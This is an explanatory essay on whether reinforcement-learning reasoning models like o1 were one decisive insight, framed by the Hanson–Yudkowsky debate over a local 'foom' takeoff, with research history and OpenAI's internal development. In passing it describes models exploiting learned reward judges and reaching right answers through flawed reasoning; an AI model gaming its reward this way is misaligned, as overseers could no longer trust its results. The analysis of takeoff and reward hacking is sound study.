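# Reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning: were they one decisive insight, and what would that mean for AI takeoff?

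## What lumpy progress means and how one episode could test it

Reasoning models are language models that developers train, largely by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before giving an answer. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in *what the hell happened with agi timelines*, calls o1 and its successor o3 the first reasoning models. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, DeepSeek-R1, in January 2025, and other developers had their own within months. The episode bears on an older dispute about whether AI progress comes mostly from a few large insights or from many small ones. If one decisive insight produced reasoning models, a single company might someday find another and leave everyone else behind. Such a lead is harder to imagine if reasoning models grew out of small steps that several laboratories were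 taking at once.

### How a reasoning model works

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes a sequence of tokens $x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}$, which are words or fragments of words, and computes the probability $p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$ of every possible next token $x_t$. To produce text, a computer draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. In pretraining, developers adjust the weights over trillions of tokens of existing text so that the model gives a high probability to the token that actually came next. The result, before any further training, is called a base model. It has absorbed many facts and worked solutions, but it was trained to continue text plausibly, which is different from answering correctly.

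A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer. To multiply 17 by 24, a model can output the answer immediately, or it can first write that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 4 is 68 and that the sum is 408. The network does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each token, so it does more calculation when it writes out the steps, and each step becomes input for the next.

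Reinforcement learning (RL) is a way of making such chains better without showing the model what a good one looks like. The model writes several answers to a question. A scoring procedure gives each answer a reward, and the training algorithm then shifts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable and low-scoring ones less so. If $\pi_\theta(y \mid q)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives the response $y$ to the question $q$, and $r(q,y)$ is the reward, training looks for weights that maximise the average reward

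$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid q)}\,[\,r(q,y)\,].$$

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which chatbot developers already used, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network trained to predict their choices supplies the score $r$. With a verifiable reward, a rule computes $r$ instead, for instance 1 if the final answer matches the known solution or the program passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. This takes little computation, and developers can repeat it millions of times, but it works only where a rule can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and programming. The rule scores only the end of the response, so the reasoning before it changes only because some ways of reasoning lead to correct answers more often than others.

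Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering a question. A longer chain of thought uses more of it, and so does making many attempts and choosing among them. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, describe it as a new axis of scaling because it can substitute for computation in training. It also makes progress harder to measure, since a higher score can come from better training, more computation per answer, or both.

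### The dispute over lumps

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. People disagree about how fast this happens and how many developers share in it. Progress is lumpy if much of the total gain comes from a few large advances, and granular if most of it comes from many small ones. For example, a hundred points of improvement would be very granular if they came from a hundred one-point advances, and very lumpy if they came from one sixty-point advance and forty one-point advances.

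The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky began arguing about this on a shared blog in the 2000s. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is their word for a takeoff in which one initially small AI system improves itself so quickly that it overtakes the rest of the world. Hanson accepts that AI could make the whole economy grow much faster, but he doubts that the growth would be local to one system.

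To overtake everyone else, a team needs an advantage that the others lack. When most of the value comes from many small advances spread across many teams, each team has only a small share of them at any time, and its lead stays small. A local takeoff therefore needs unusually lumpy progress, in which a few large advances provide much of the value. Hanson (2019), in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, calls such a takeoff unlikely because innovation is rarely that lumpy. In a September 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he gave the example of the best locomotive available at each date from about 1800. Locomotives sometimes improved in jumps, but the biggest jumps made up a small part of the total improvement. He added that a big idea usually needs many small complementary ones before it works, which smooths its effect. He allows exceptions, including nuclear weapons and the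 origin of humans.

Lumpiness also affects how much warning people get. In Hanson's example, a technology that arrives all at once, on average two centuries from now, has a one in two hundred chance of arriving next year. When a technology accumulates piece by piece, people can see it while it is still half finished.

Yudkowsky thought he saw a lump in October 2017, when Google's laboratory DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go. Earlier versions of AlphaGo had trained on the games of human experts. AlphaGo Zero started without any and reached a superhuman level after three days of playing against itself. Its design was also simpler, with one neural network doing the work for which its predecessor had needed two. (Its training signal was a verifiable reward in all but name, since the rules of Go settle who has won.)

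In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo Zero was evidence against Hanson's views. Hanson had expected the need for accumulated knowledge of each domain to hold back rapid gains, yet DeepMind discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and the program played better. Hanson had also expected that no single laboratory could pull far ahead, because fitting AI to a domain would take components from a market of suppliers, but AlphaGo Zero did not depend on such a market. In about two years, Go programs had also gone from never coming close to beating a professional to playing far better than any human, without any AI improving itself. Yudkowsky conceded that Go is a closed system that suits self-play and that AlphaGo is not a general AI, but he still held that these results would not be expected if Hanson were right.

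Hanson immediately answered that computer science already had many simple tools that outperform humans at something, such as sorting algorithms and linear regression, and that AlphaGo Zero was one more. He argued that systems as broad as the economy would need complicated combinations of such tools, and that finding another gives little evidence of how many are still missing.

Hanson replied more fully in March 2018 and suggested how lumpiness might be measured. Most earthquakes are small and a few are enormous. Because this distribution is known, people already expect an enormous earthquake now and then, and seeing one should hardly change their estimate of the distribution. Hanson said the same of large terrorist attacks and of AlphaGo Zero. Two big lumps in a row would be stronger evidence. Yudkowsky had publicly asked what could change Hanson's mind short of the world ending. Hanson answered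 that unusually unequal citation counts in recent machine-learning research would be another indicator, and he thought the data already existed.

How much one lump should count against Hanson's view depends on how rare such lumps would be if he were right. Suppose that jumps like AlphaGo Zero arrive at random, on average once a decade if progress is granular and three times a decade if it is lumpy. The chance of at least one in a given decade is then 63 per cent on the granular view and 95 per cent on the lumpy view, so seeing one raises the odds of the lumpy view by a factor of only 1.5. Seeing at least two raises them by a factor of 3. But if the granular rate is only once a century, seeing one raises the odds tenfold. These rates are invented, but they show that the disagreement is about how often such jumps should occur if progress is granular. Hanson addressed this in the 2019 interview,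 saying that AlphaGo was a lump and that it was in line with the lumpiness of the previous seventy years of computing.

Reasoning models are an obvious candidate for another lump. But people picked out AlphaGo Zero and o1 because they were striking, and a fair count would also include the uneventful years.

### What citations and topic counts can show

Hanson's citation test assumes that larger advances attract more citations, so a field with lumpier progress should have an unusual spread of citations. That spread is nearly the same in every field, after adjusting for some fields citing more than others, and Hanson expected machine learning to be no exception.

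The regularity he relied on goes back to *Universality of citation distributions* by Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano (2008). They divided each paper's citations by the average for its field and year, and found that the ratio followed about the same curve in every discipline they examined. The curve is lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the ratio has a bell-shaped distribution, here with a variance of about 1.3. Under such a curve, the top 10% of papers collect about 44% of all citations, the top 1% about 12%, and the bottom half about 13%.

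Whether that counts as lumpy is partly a matter of taste. Hanson stresses that the most-cited papers receive a fairly small share of all citations. The wiki page *Lumpiness* raises the opposite worry, that citations are very uneven everywhere and that this ordinary unevenness might be enough for a local takeoff. Citations look even more concentrated when measured in other ways. Frahm and Shepelyansky (2026), in *Gini coefficient of scientists and universities*, analysed each leading scientist's publications separately and found that the top tenth of articles received 71 per cent of the citations.

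The common baseline is less reliable than Hanson assumed. *Universality of citation distributions revisited* (Waltman, van Eck and van Raan, 2011) extended the comparison to 184 fields. If all fields shared one curve, about a tenth of the papers in each field would belong to the overall top tenth. The share fell outside the range of 9 to 11 per cent in 55 fields, compared with about 13 expected by chance. It was 7 per cent in crystallography and 14 per cent in the materials science of paper and wood. Excluding uncited papers removed much of the discrepancy. Counting only three years of citations made it considerably larger, and only short windows like that are available for a recent burst of research.

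The review *Science of science* (2022) describes how Radicchi and Castellano raised each field's rescaled citation counts to a power $\alpha$, fitted to the data, to bring nearly all fields back onto one curve. The need for this adjustment counts against Hanson's argument, because fields that need different powers have different degrees of inequality. If counts are lognormal, the spread of $\ln c$ is inversely proportional to $\alpha$.

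Even with a perfect baseline, citations might not measure progress well. Hanson himself noted that if researchers cite an advance according to its rank within its field, rather than its absolute size, every field will show the same citation curve however lumpy its progress. He thought this unlikely, but suggested that patent values might be more direct evidence. Publishing habits also affect how concentrated citations are. *From Rapid Release to Reinforced Elite* (2025) reports stronger citation inequality among preprints, which authors post before peer review, than in journals, and machine-learning researchers rely heavily on preprints. Citations also miss advances that companies keep secret, which may include their best methods.

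With those reservations, the study that comes closest to running Hanson's test gives Yudkowsky some support. In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) analysed 7.2 million computer-science papers. They measured inequality in citations by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every paper has the same number and approaches 1 when a single paper has them all. The coefficient was flat until 2017, the year researchers at Google introduced the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. It then climbed from 0.60 to a peak of 0.69. If citation counts were lognormal, the share going to the most-cited tenth of papers would have risen from about 46 to about 56 per cent. The change is real, but Hanson asked a slightly different question. He had in mind papers of the same age, while Lu and colleagues pooled the citations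 that papers of all ages received in a given year. Their usable citation data also begin only in 2012, and a rise within computer science does not show that the field differs from others.

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, compared papers across disciplines and found that citations were more unequal among those that use AI than among those that do not. They studied AI as a tool in other sciences, though, so the result is better evidence about where scientists' attention goes than about how AI itself advances.

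Khanbayov and Kurban also measured attention, in the most direct recent study of whether AI research moves in jumps. They assigned topics to 80,814 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2017 and 2025 and counted the papers on each topic by year. Papers on language models numbered fewer than 340 a year through 2022, then 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025. Papers on diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators, rose from about 128 in 2022 to 2,101 in 2025. Papers on reinforcement learning increased every year without a visible jump, from about 138 to about 1,202. Khanbayov and Kurban call the sudden rises phase transitions and contrast them with the smooth growth of reinforcement learning.

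The five conferences together accepted eight times as many papers in 2025 as in 2017. Reinforcement learning made up about 6 per cent of the total in both years, so its smooth growth mostly reflects the growth of the conferences. That growth also makes it easier for a topic to meet their definition of an explosion, which is a tripling of its 2022 count by 2025. A topic that kept the same share of papers would have grown 2.3-fold. Even so, only 30 of the 223 topics they tested reached the threshold.

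Whether the rise of reasoning models looks like a jump depends on which keyword is counted. Papers with the keyword "reasoning" went from 47 in 2024 to 216 in 2025, which looks like a jump, but papers with the keyword "reinforcement learning", the method that produced the models, increased steadily. That steady increase hides a change within reinforcement learning. *Paper Espresso* (2026) tracked keywords month by month and found that RLHF gave way to verifiable rewards and to GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1. The conference counts also give a much-cited paper the same weight as an ignored one, and a wave of papers in the year after o1 may show only that researchers had heard about o1.

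### Four tests for a single episode

Counts over a whole field are thus too coarse to show what kind of advance reasoning models were. A single well-documented case can be examined more closely, and the Hanson–Yudkowsky exchange suggests four questions to ask about it. The first, from Hanson's remark about complementary ideas, is whether the parts already existed. The second, from Yudkowsky's stress on speed, is whether the gain was abrupt. The third, from the locomotive example, is how large the gain was compared with ordinary progress over the same period. The fourth, from the claim that no laboratory should pull far ahead, is how long the first developer had the capability to itself.

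| Test | Prediction if progress is lumpy | Prediction if progress is granular |
|---|---|---|
| Prior parts | A crucial idea was missing until OpenAI found it | Earlier work by many groups contained nearly all the parts |
| Abruptness | Results followed the old trend, then jumped with one method | Results climbed through a series of intermediate methods and models |
| Size | The gain was worth years of ordinary progress, over a wide range of tasks | The gain was worth months, or was large only on a few kinds of task |
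| Exclusivity | Rivals needed years, or had to obtain the secret | Several rivals caught up within months, largely by their own work |

The two columns make Hanson and Yudkowsky look further apart than they are. Hanson can accept an occasional large jump, provided such jumps are no more common in AI than elsewhere. Yudkowsky doesn't require the parts to be new. In 2017 he allowed that DeepMind's edge might lie in knowing how to use existing ideas such as ResNets, a published design for deep networks. (Paul Christiano, whose case for gradual progress comes up later, differs from both.) Finding all the parts of o1 in earlier papers would therefore be evidence against a single decisive insight, but weaker evidence against a large jump that came from combining those parts.

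An episode can also look lumpy on some of the four tests and not on others. *Lumpiness* distinguishes small insights that each improve a system a little from small insights that do almost nothing until the last one is in place and performance leaps. The second pattern looks granular on the test of prior parts and lumpy on the test of abruptness. Similarly, an idea can be new and sudden but add little, and a very large gain can take two years of scaling.

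Exclusivity is the hardest of the four to interpret, because it also depends on secrecy and resources. Yudkowsky's explanations for why nobody else could simply build AlphaGo Zero were Google's specialised chips, which others generally could not get, and a silo of expertise inside DeepMind. Neither has much to do with the size of the idea. A short lag is just as ambiguous, because a rival who knows that a method works can stop searching elsewhere, employees change jobs, and a follower may be able to use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The think tank CFG, in *Beyond the AI hype*, took DeepSeek's arrival as a sign that efficiency gains were lowering the barrier to entry, which would shorten lags for large and small ideas alike. A very large insight could spread in weeks if it is simple to describe, and a leader might stay ahead for years through many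 small engineering tricks that are not individually worth a paper.

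## The research published before o1, 2021 to 2024

Almost all the ideas behind o1 had appeared in papers before September 2024, which is evidence against it having depended on a crucial idea that only OpenAI had. Researchers at OpenAI, Google, Stanford, Meta and DeepSeek had described written-out reasoning, automatic marking of answers, training on a model's own successful attempts and heavy use of test-time compute. But nobody had published a system that combined these methods on a large scale, and some published results suggested that building one would be a poor investment.

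### Verifiers and worked examples

School arithmetic was still hard for language models in October 2021, when OpenAI released GSM8K, a set of 8,500 word problems that each take two to eight steps to solve. OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters (also called weights), solved only about a third of them even after fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, specialised set of examples. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) extrapolated that fine-tuning alone would need a model of $10^{16}$ parameters, more than 50,000 times the size of GPT-3, to reach 80 per cent.

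"Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems" (OpenAI, 2021) proposed adding a verifier, a second network that estimates how likely a solution is to be correct. The first network, the generator, wrote 100 solutions to each training problem. A program marked each solution right or wrong by its final answer, and the verifier learned to predict these marks. On a new problem, the generator again wrote 100 solutions, and the system returned the one with the highest verifier score. With a verifier, a model with 6 billion parameters slightly outperformed a fine-tuned model with 175 billion parameters and no verifier.

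Much of a reasoning model is already present here. The generator wrote out its steps (without them, the smaller model's score fell from 20.6 to 5.2 per cent), a rule marked its solutions, and more computation per question raised accuracy. But Cobbe and colleagues used the marks only to train the verifier, so the generator learned nothing from which of its own solutions had worked. The verifier also made mistakes. Accuracy rose up to about 400 candidates per question and then fell, because a larger pool held more wrong solutions that the verifier could mistake for correct ones. The forecast of $10^{16}$ parameters turned out to be far too high. Two years later, *TinyGSM* (2023) reported 81.5 per cent from a model of 1.3 billion parameters with a verifier, after training on problems and solutions written by GPT-3.5.

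Chain-of-thought prompting required no training. In January 2022, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reported that with eight worked examples placed before each question, Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM set a record on GSM8K, ahead of GPT-3 with its verifier. The method helped only models of around 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller ones wrote fluent but illogical chains and did worse than when they answered directly. As a control, models wrote a row of dots in place of the steps, which brought almost no improvement, so the extra tokens alone do not explain the gain. Prompting leaves the weights unchanged, so it can only draw on reasoning that the model picked up in earlier training.

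### Training a model on its own successes

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, published a simple way to change the weights as well. Their Self-Taught Reasoner, from March 2022, is a loop:

1. The model sees a few worked examples and writes a chain of thought and an answer for every question in a training set.
2. A program keeps the chains that reached the correct answer and discards the rest.
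3. For each question it got wrong, the model sees the correct answer as a hint and writes a chain that leads to it. The program keeps the successful chains and deletes the hint, as if the model had needed none.
4. The researchers fine-tune the original model on everything the program has kept.
5. The new model attempts the questions again, and the loop continues until accuracy stops rising.

Zelikman and colleagues pointed out that this approximates reinforcement learning. If $J$ is the average reward that reinforcement learning maximises, and $r(q,y)$ is again 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, the direction in which to adjust the weights is

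$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid q)}\,[\,r(q,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid q)\,].$$

Only correct responses adjust the model, and each does so exactly as fine-tuning on it would. Apart from the hints, STaR was therefore already a rough form of reinforcement learning on chains of thought with a verifiable reward.

Its results were mixed. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, improved from 36.6 to 72.5 per cent on a test of common sense, about level with a version of GPT-3 thirty times its size that had been trained to answer directly. On GSM8K it improved only from 3.1 to 10.7 per cent. There, the model attempted each question once per round, without a hint, and its chains had about as many calculation steps as the human solutions, or fewer. The method did not work on GPT-2, an older and weaker model, even for addition.

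Google's DeepMind tried the same kind of training that year on a much larger model, with 70 billion parameters. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) had the model attempt each of 7,118 GSM8K problems 96 times and fine-tuned it on the chains of reasoning that reached correct answers, for up to five rounds. Its error rate, measured on the most common of 96 answers to each problem, fell from 41.5 to 23.5 per cent. A model trained to imitate human solutions had an error rate of 22.3 per cent, so training that checked only final answers worked nearly as well.

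The model trained on final answers seemed to reason worse than the imitator, though. Among solutions with correct answers, human graders found a mistake in 19.8 per cent of its solutions and 11.4 per cent of the imitator's. The graders disagreed so often that the plausible ranges overlap, but the result fitted a common worry that rewarding answers alone teaches a model to reach correct answers through faulty reasoning. The best system in the study used a learned judge both in training and in choosing answers, and cut the final-answer error rate to 12.7 per cent.

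A year later, *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) applied a similar loop to Google's PaLM 2 models, using harder mathematics and programming problems. The loop clearly beat fine-tuning on human solutions alone, and larger models gained more from it. This was probably the most encouraging public sign that the method would scale.

### Better judges and more computation per answer

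OpenAI's published work took a different approach. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) paid people to label individual steps of solutions as good or bad, and used about 800,000 labels to train a process reward model, which scores every step. A solution's score was the product of the probabilities that its steps were correct. Given up to 1,860 solutions per problem from a version of GPT-4, the reward model picked one with the correct answer for 78.2 per cent of 500 problems from MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. On recent science and mathematics exams, choosing among 100 solutions, it scored 72.9 per cent, against 63.8 for a reward model trained only on final answers and 61.3 for a majority vote. Lightman and colleagues called reinforcement learning on the model that wrote the solutions "a natural next step" and deliberately left it out.

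DeepSeek took that step publicly in February 2024, on a small model. In *DeepSeekMath*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a large amount of mathematical text, after which it scored 36.2 per cent on MATH. Fine-tuning on worked solutions raised the score to 46.8 per cent, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 51.7 per cent, close to the 52.9 per cent they list for GPT-4. For the reinforcement learning, they introduced GRPO, which compares each answer's score with those of other answers to the same question, so it doesn't need one of the large networks that the standard algorithm uses.

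DeepSeekMath is the closest published predecessor of DeepSeek-R1, but Shao and colleagues drew cautious conclusions from it. They measured how often at least one of $K$ attempts at a problem was correct, and how often the most common of $K$ answers was correct. Reinforcement learning improved only the second measure. It made the model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve, but did not extend the range of problems it could solve at all. The researchers suspected that this was partly because they had used a narrow set of questions and plain sampling. They planned to try better step judges and tree search, in which a program explores many branching partial solutions.

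They also used a learned judge to supply the reward, and reported that this beat a method with a rule-based reward. But the method with the judge also lowered the probability of bad answers, which the rule-based method ignored, so the comparison doesn't show whether a rule would have worked as well in the same algorithm.

In August 2024, a month before o1, *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) examined how best to use a fixed amount of computation to answer a question. It compared search guided by a step judge with repeated revision by a model fine-tuned to correct its own answers. Easy questions gained more from revision, while hard ones could gain more from trying separate approaches. Choosing the method by difficulty matched the accuracy of picking the best of many independent answers, with about a quarter of the computation. That figure excludes the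 computation used to estimate difficulty, which took 2,048 attempts per question. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) later compared such strategies on eight open models and also found that none was always best.

Snell and colleagues also compared a small model with one about fourteen times larger, at equal total computation. Suppose developers train each model on $X$ tokens and then have the large one generate $Y$ tokens for users. By the usual rule of thumb, a training token takes three times as much computation as a generated one. The small model can then generate $14+39X/Y$ times as many tokens for the same total, or 53 times as many if $X=Y$. On questions that the small model sometimes got right, generating these extra tokens could more than make up for its smaller size. On the hardest questions it helped very little,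 and the computation was better used to train a larger model. All of this relied on learned judges and special fine-tuning rather than on training a model by reinforcement learning to produce one long chain.

### Why nobody did it at scale sooner

By early 2025 people were asking why progress had been so slow. Developers had used RLHF for years, chain-of-thought prompting was famous, and STaR had shown how to train a model on chains of thought. If reinforcement learning on those chains was an obvious idea, somebody should have tried it with a large model and a large budget in 2022 or 2023. The delay is also a problem for the granular view, since competing laboratories should combine obvious parts quickly.

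One answer is that the base models were too weak. Reinforcement learning can only reward a correct answer if the model sometimes produces one. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that 64 attempts include a success is $1-(1-p)^{64}$, which is 96 per cent when $p$ is 5 per cent and 6 per cent when $p$ is 0.1 per cent. GPT-2's failure in STaR fits this explanation. So do the small gains that *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (Havrilla, Du and colleagues, 2024) reported for Meta's Llama 2. The best method raised the 7-billion-parameter version's score on GSM8K from 41 to 48 per cent and the 13-billion version's from 48 to 53. Improvement stopped after two rounds, and the models barely explored beyond solutions they could already produce.

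But this cannot be the whole explanation for OpenAI. Lightman's judge could only choose among solutions that GPT-4 had written, so by May 2023 GPT-4 could already produce a correct answer to at least 78 per cent of the MATH problems, given enough attempts. It may still not have routinely noticed and corrected its own mistakes, which a long chain requires. Snell and colleagues observed that even strong commercial models could not correct themselves well on MATH without special fine-tuning. Later experiments directly tested what a base model must be able to do before this kind of training helps.

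Short context lengths, which limit how much text a model can handle at once, explain less. Cobbe and colleagues capped solutions at 400 tokens and Shao and colleagues at 1,024, which leaves little room to try an approach, abandon it and start again. But Shao and colleagues' model, DeepSeekMath, had trained on passages of about 4,000 tokens, so their cap was at least partly a choice. The problems were also short, and a model gains little from a long chain of reasoning on a question that takes five lines of arithmetic.

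A shortage of checkable problems is more plausible for 2022, when researchers worked with a few thousand at a time, than for early 2024, when DeepSeek was using about 144,000 questions. A company that could pay for 800,000 step labels could presumably have paid for more questions with known answers if it had thought they were a better use of the money.

The papers give more support to the view that researchers put their effort into step judges and search. They had good reason to, because a mark on the final answer does not show which step of a long solution went wrong, and most attempts at hard problems fail. Uesato and colleagues had also found more flawed reasoning without step-level feedback, and Lightman and colleagues expected such feedback to be safer as well as more accurate. Several groups then built judges that needed no human labels. *Enhancing Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs by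 Stepwise Correction* (2024) lists four: Math-Shepherd, OmegaPRM, MiPS and ReST-MCTS. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) later reported that search of this kind let a model with 1 billion parameters beat one with 405 billion on MATH problems.

However, Lightman and colleagues had compared judges at choosing answers to new problems, where no answer key is available. During training there is one, and a simple rule can apply it almost without error, while a learned judge has weaknesses that the model being trained can exploit. When Snell and colleagues trained a judge on OpenAI's public step labels, merely picking the best-scoring of many PaLM 2 answers was enough to exploit it. The evidence that step judges were better at selection was sound, but it gave little indication of which reward would stay reliable through a long training run.

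The remaining possible explanation is that organisations were unwilling to commit compute. The published runs were small. One pass over DeepSeek's questions, with 64 answers each at the maximum length, is about 9.4 billion tokens, under 2 per cent of the 500 billion in the mathematical training that preceded it. But the small runs gave little reason to pay for a big one. Havrilla and colleagues saw improvement stop after at most about a million samples, and DeepSeek's gain looked like better reliability on familiar problems. A manager who saw those results could sensibly have spent the money on pretraining instead. Papers also cover only the work that organisations chose to publish, and OpenAI was pursuing the method privately during 2023.

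These explanations probably reinforced one another. Small experiments on weak models gave disappointing results, so researchers had no reason to collect more problems, allow longer chains of reasoning or buy more compute. If so, the method may have done little until several conditions were met at once, and then improved quickly. Many laboratories would have had better base models at about the same time, which would help to explain a short lag between them. The published experiments are too small and too different to settle this.

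### Idea, proof and recipe

The "insight" behind o1 could mean three things. One is the idea of rewarding a model for chains of thought that end in correct answers. That idea was public by March 2022, and DeepMind had tried it on a 70-billion-parameter model by November. If the test is whether the parts already existed, this counts clearly against a single decisive insight at OpenAI. But hindsight makes the idea look more useful than it was in 2023, when the literature did not single it out from other promising ideas, such as tree search, self-revision and models that judge each reasoning step.

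The insight could also be that the idea works at scale, meaning that accuracy keeps rising with more training and longer chains of thought. No paper before o1 had established this, and DeepSeekMath and the Llama 2 experiments suggested otherwise. Whoever learned it first had an advantage, because they could commit a large budget to it while others were still dividing theirs among the alternatives. But this knowledge is hard to keep secret. OpenAI revealed it by announcing o1, even though it withheld the method.

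Or it could be a working recipe: a suitable base model, a large stock of problems, a reward that the model cannot exploit, a stable training algorithm, and the software to generate and score millions of long answers. GRPO was public seven months before o1, but no full recipe for a comparable model was public until DeepSeek-R1. A competitor that knew only that o1 worked still had to develop the recipe or get it from someone else.

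## OpenAI's o1, from internal prototype to product

OpenAI's researchers had convincing evidence for the method behind o1 by the autumn of 2023, ten or eleven months before anyone outside the company could use it. OpenAI released an early version, called o1-preview, on 12 September 2024, and to people who first encountered o1 then, it was a sudden jump. Inside the company, researchers had made years of attempts, many of which failed, before one result changed several of their minds. The team then spent most of a year scaling it up. On the test of abruptness, o1 looks lumpy from its public results but much less so from the work that led to them.

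### The work before the 2023 result

Giambattista Parascandolo joined OpenAI in 2021 to work on reasoning. He showed some of his slides from that year in a talk three weeks after OpenAI announced o1 in *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024). One slide showed a problem given to GPT-3, which had to find the total weight of potatoes sold by a shop that sold 29 bags and then another 17, at 7 kilograms a bag. GPT-3 answered 46 kilograms, which is the number of bags. When Parascandolo added an instruction to think about it first, GPT-3 worked out 203 and 119 kilograms and gave the correct total of 322. Google's researchers published chain-of-thought prompting in January 2022, and Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, dates the paper behind the phrase "think step by step" to May of that year. So at least one person at OpenAI was using the technique before either paper appeared.

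But prompted chains of thought were short and unreliable, and the web offered little material for training better ones because people rarely write down their inner monologue. Parascandolo and others hoped that reinforcement learning would let a model develop its own way of reasoning.

Noam Brown, who had built programs for poker and the board game Diplomacy, was more pessimistic. In those games, letting a program calculate before each move had helped as much as making its network a thousand to a hundred thousand times larger. Language models had no equally general way to use extra time. In a June 2025 interview, Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, Brown recalled telling Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, in late 2021 that finding one would take a long time. Sutskever thought it might not be that hard. Brown did not know that Sutskever and colleagues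 were already trying reinforcement learning for this. Their early work did not produce a reasoning model, but Brown says later work built on it.

In *Jakub and Szymon*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, credits Sutskever, Jakub Pachocki, Szymon Sidor and Lukasz Kaiser with the initial ideas. Pachocki and Sidor had earlier scaled up reinforcement learning on the video game Dota, when the conventional wisdom was that it would not scale.

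Hunter Lightman, whose study of step judges is discussed in the previous section, joined OpenAI in 2022 and worked on mathematics in a team known as MathGen, which built several specialised systems for solving maths problems. In an October 2024 interview, Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, Lightman said he was at first less confident in the project than Brown. Then, after "a bunch of fixes and changes", the team trained a model with the new method, and it scored higher on maths tests than any of their specialised systems.

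The model had also started to backtrack in its chains of thought. When it got stuck, it wrote that something was wrong and looked for another approach. Lightman had long wanted to see this but had doubted that a network trained to predict the next token would ever do it. Brown remembers that the team discussed at length how to build in such behaviour. Eventually they decided to try letting the model produce longer chains, at least as a baseline, and backtracking and self-correction appeared without anyone designing them. Brown dates the conclusive evidence to October or November 2023.

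Much of the published research had gone into learned judges and search procedures, but a simpler method had done better than OpenAI's own specialised systems. The surprise was more how well it worked to reward a model for correct chains of thought than that it could be done.

### What leaked

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and within days the project was in the news. Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) reported that several researchers had written to the board about a discovery they said could threaten humanity. It also described a project called Q* (pronounced "Q star"), which some staff considered a possible breakthrough. Reuters had not seen the letter and could not verify what Q* could do. Its source said the model solved maths problems only at the level of grade-school students, but that this had made researchers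 very optimistic.

The excitement over grade-school maths was odd, because Lightman and colleagues' system had solved most of a set of high-school competition problems six months earlier. The Information reported that OpenAI's prototype could solve maths problems it had not seen before. The prototype may have been small, or its way of reaching answers may have mattered more than the difficulty of the problems. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of language models, joked about the reported breakthrough in reply to a screenshot of Microsoft's OpenAI-powered Bing denying that Australia exists.

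A more detailed leak followed in July 2024, when Reuters' *OpenAI working on new reasoning technology under code name 'Strawberry'* (2024) reported that Strawberry was the new name for Q*. (Lightman says the name came from somebody in the room eating strawberries.) Two people had seen demonstrations earlier that year in which the system answered science and maths questions that no commercial model could. One source said it involved a special form of training after pretraining, and a source also compared it to STaR, a 2022 Stanford method that fine-tunes a model on its own successful chains of thought. How Strawberry worked was a closely guarded secret even within OpenAI.

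Two months before o1's release, anyone who followed the news could therefore have known roughly what it would be, though few people seem to have worked it out. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024), published days after the Reuters report, placed human reasoning "somewhere on the horizon". On release day, Metz's *OpenAI releases o1 model with human-like reasoning* (2024) identified o1 as the model that staff had called Strawberry.

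### Ten months of scaling

During those ten months, OpenAI first had to decide how much to invest in the prototype, and its staff disagreed. In 2023 the company was smaller and had less compute, so chips and researchers for this project had to come from other projects. Brown told Latent Space that this choice was controversial and made some people unhappy, and that colleagues questioned whether the results would generalise. Many of those working on reinforcement learning also valued it as a way to learn more from less data, because they expected to run out of training text before they ran out of chips.

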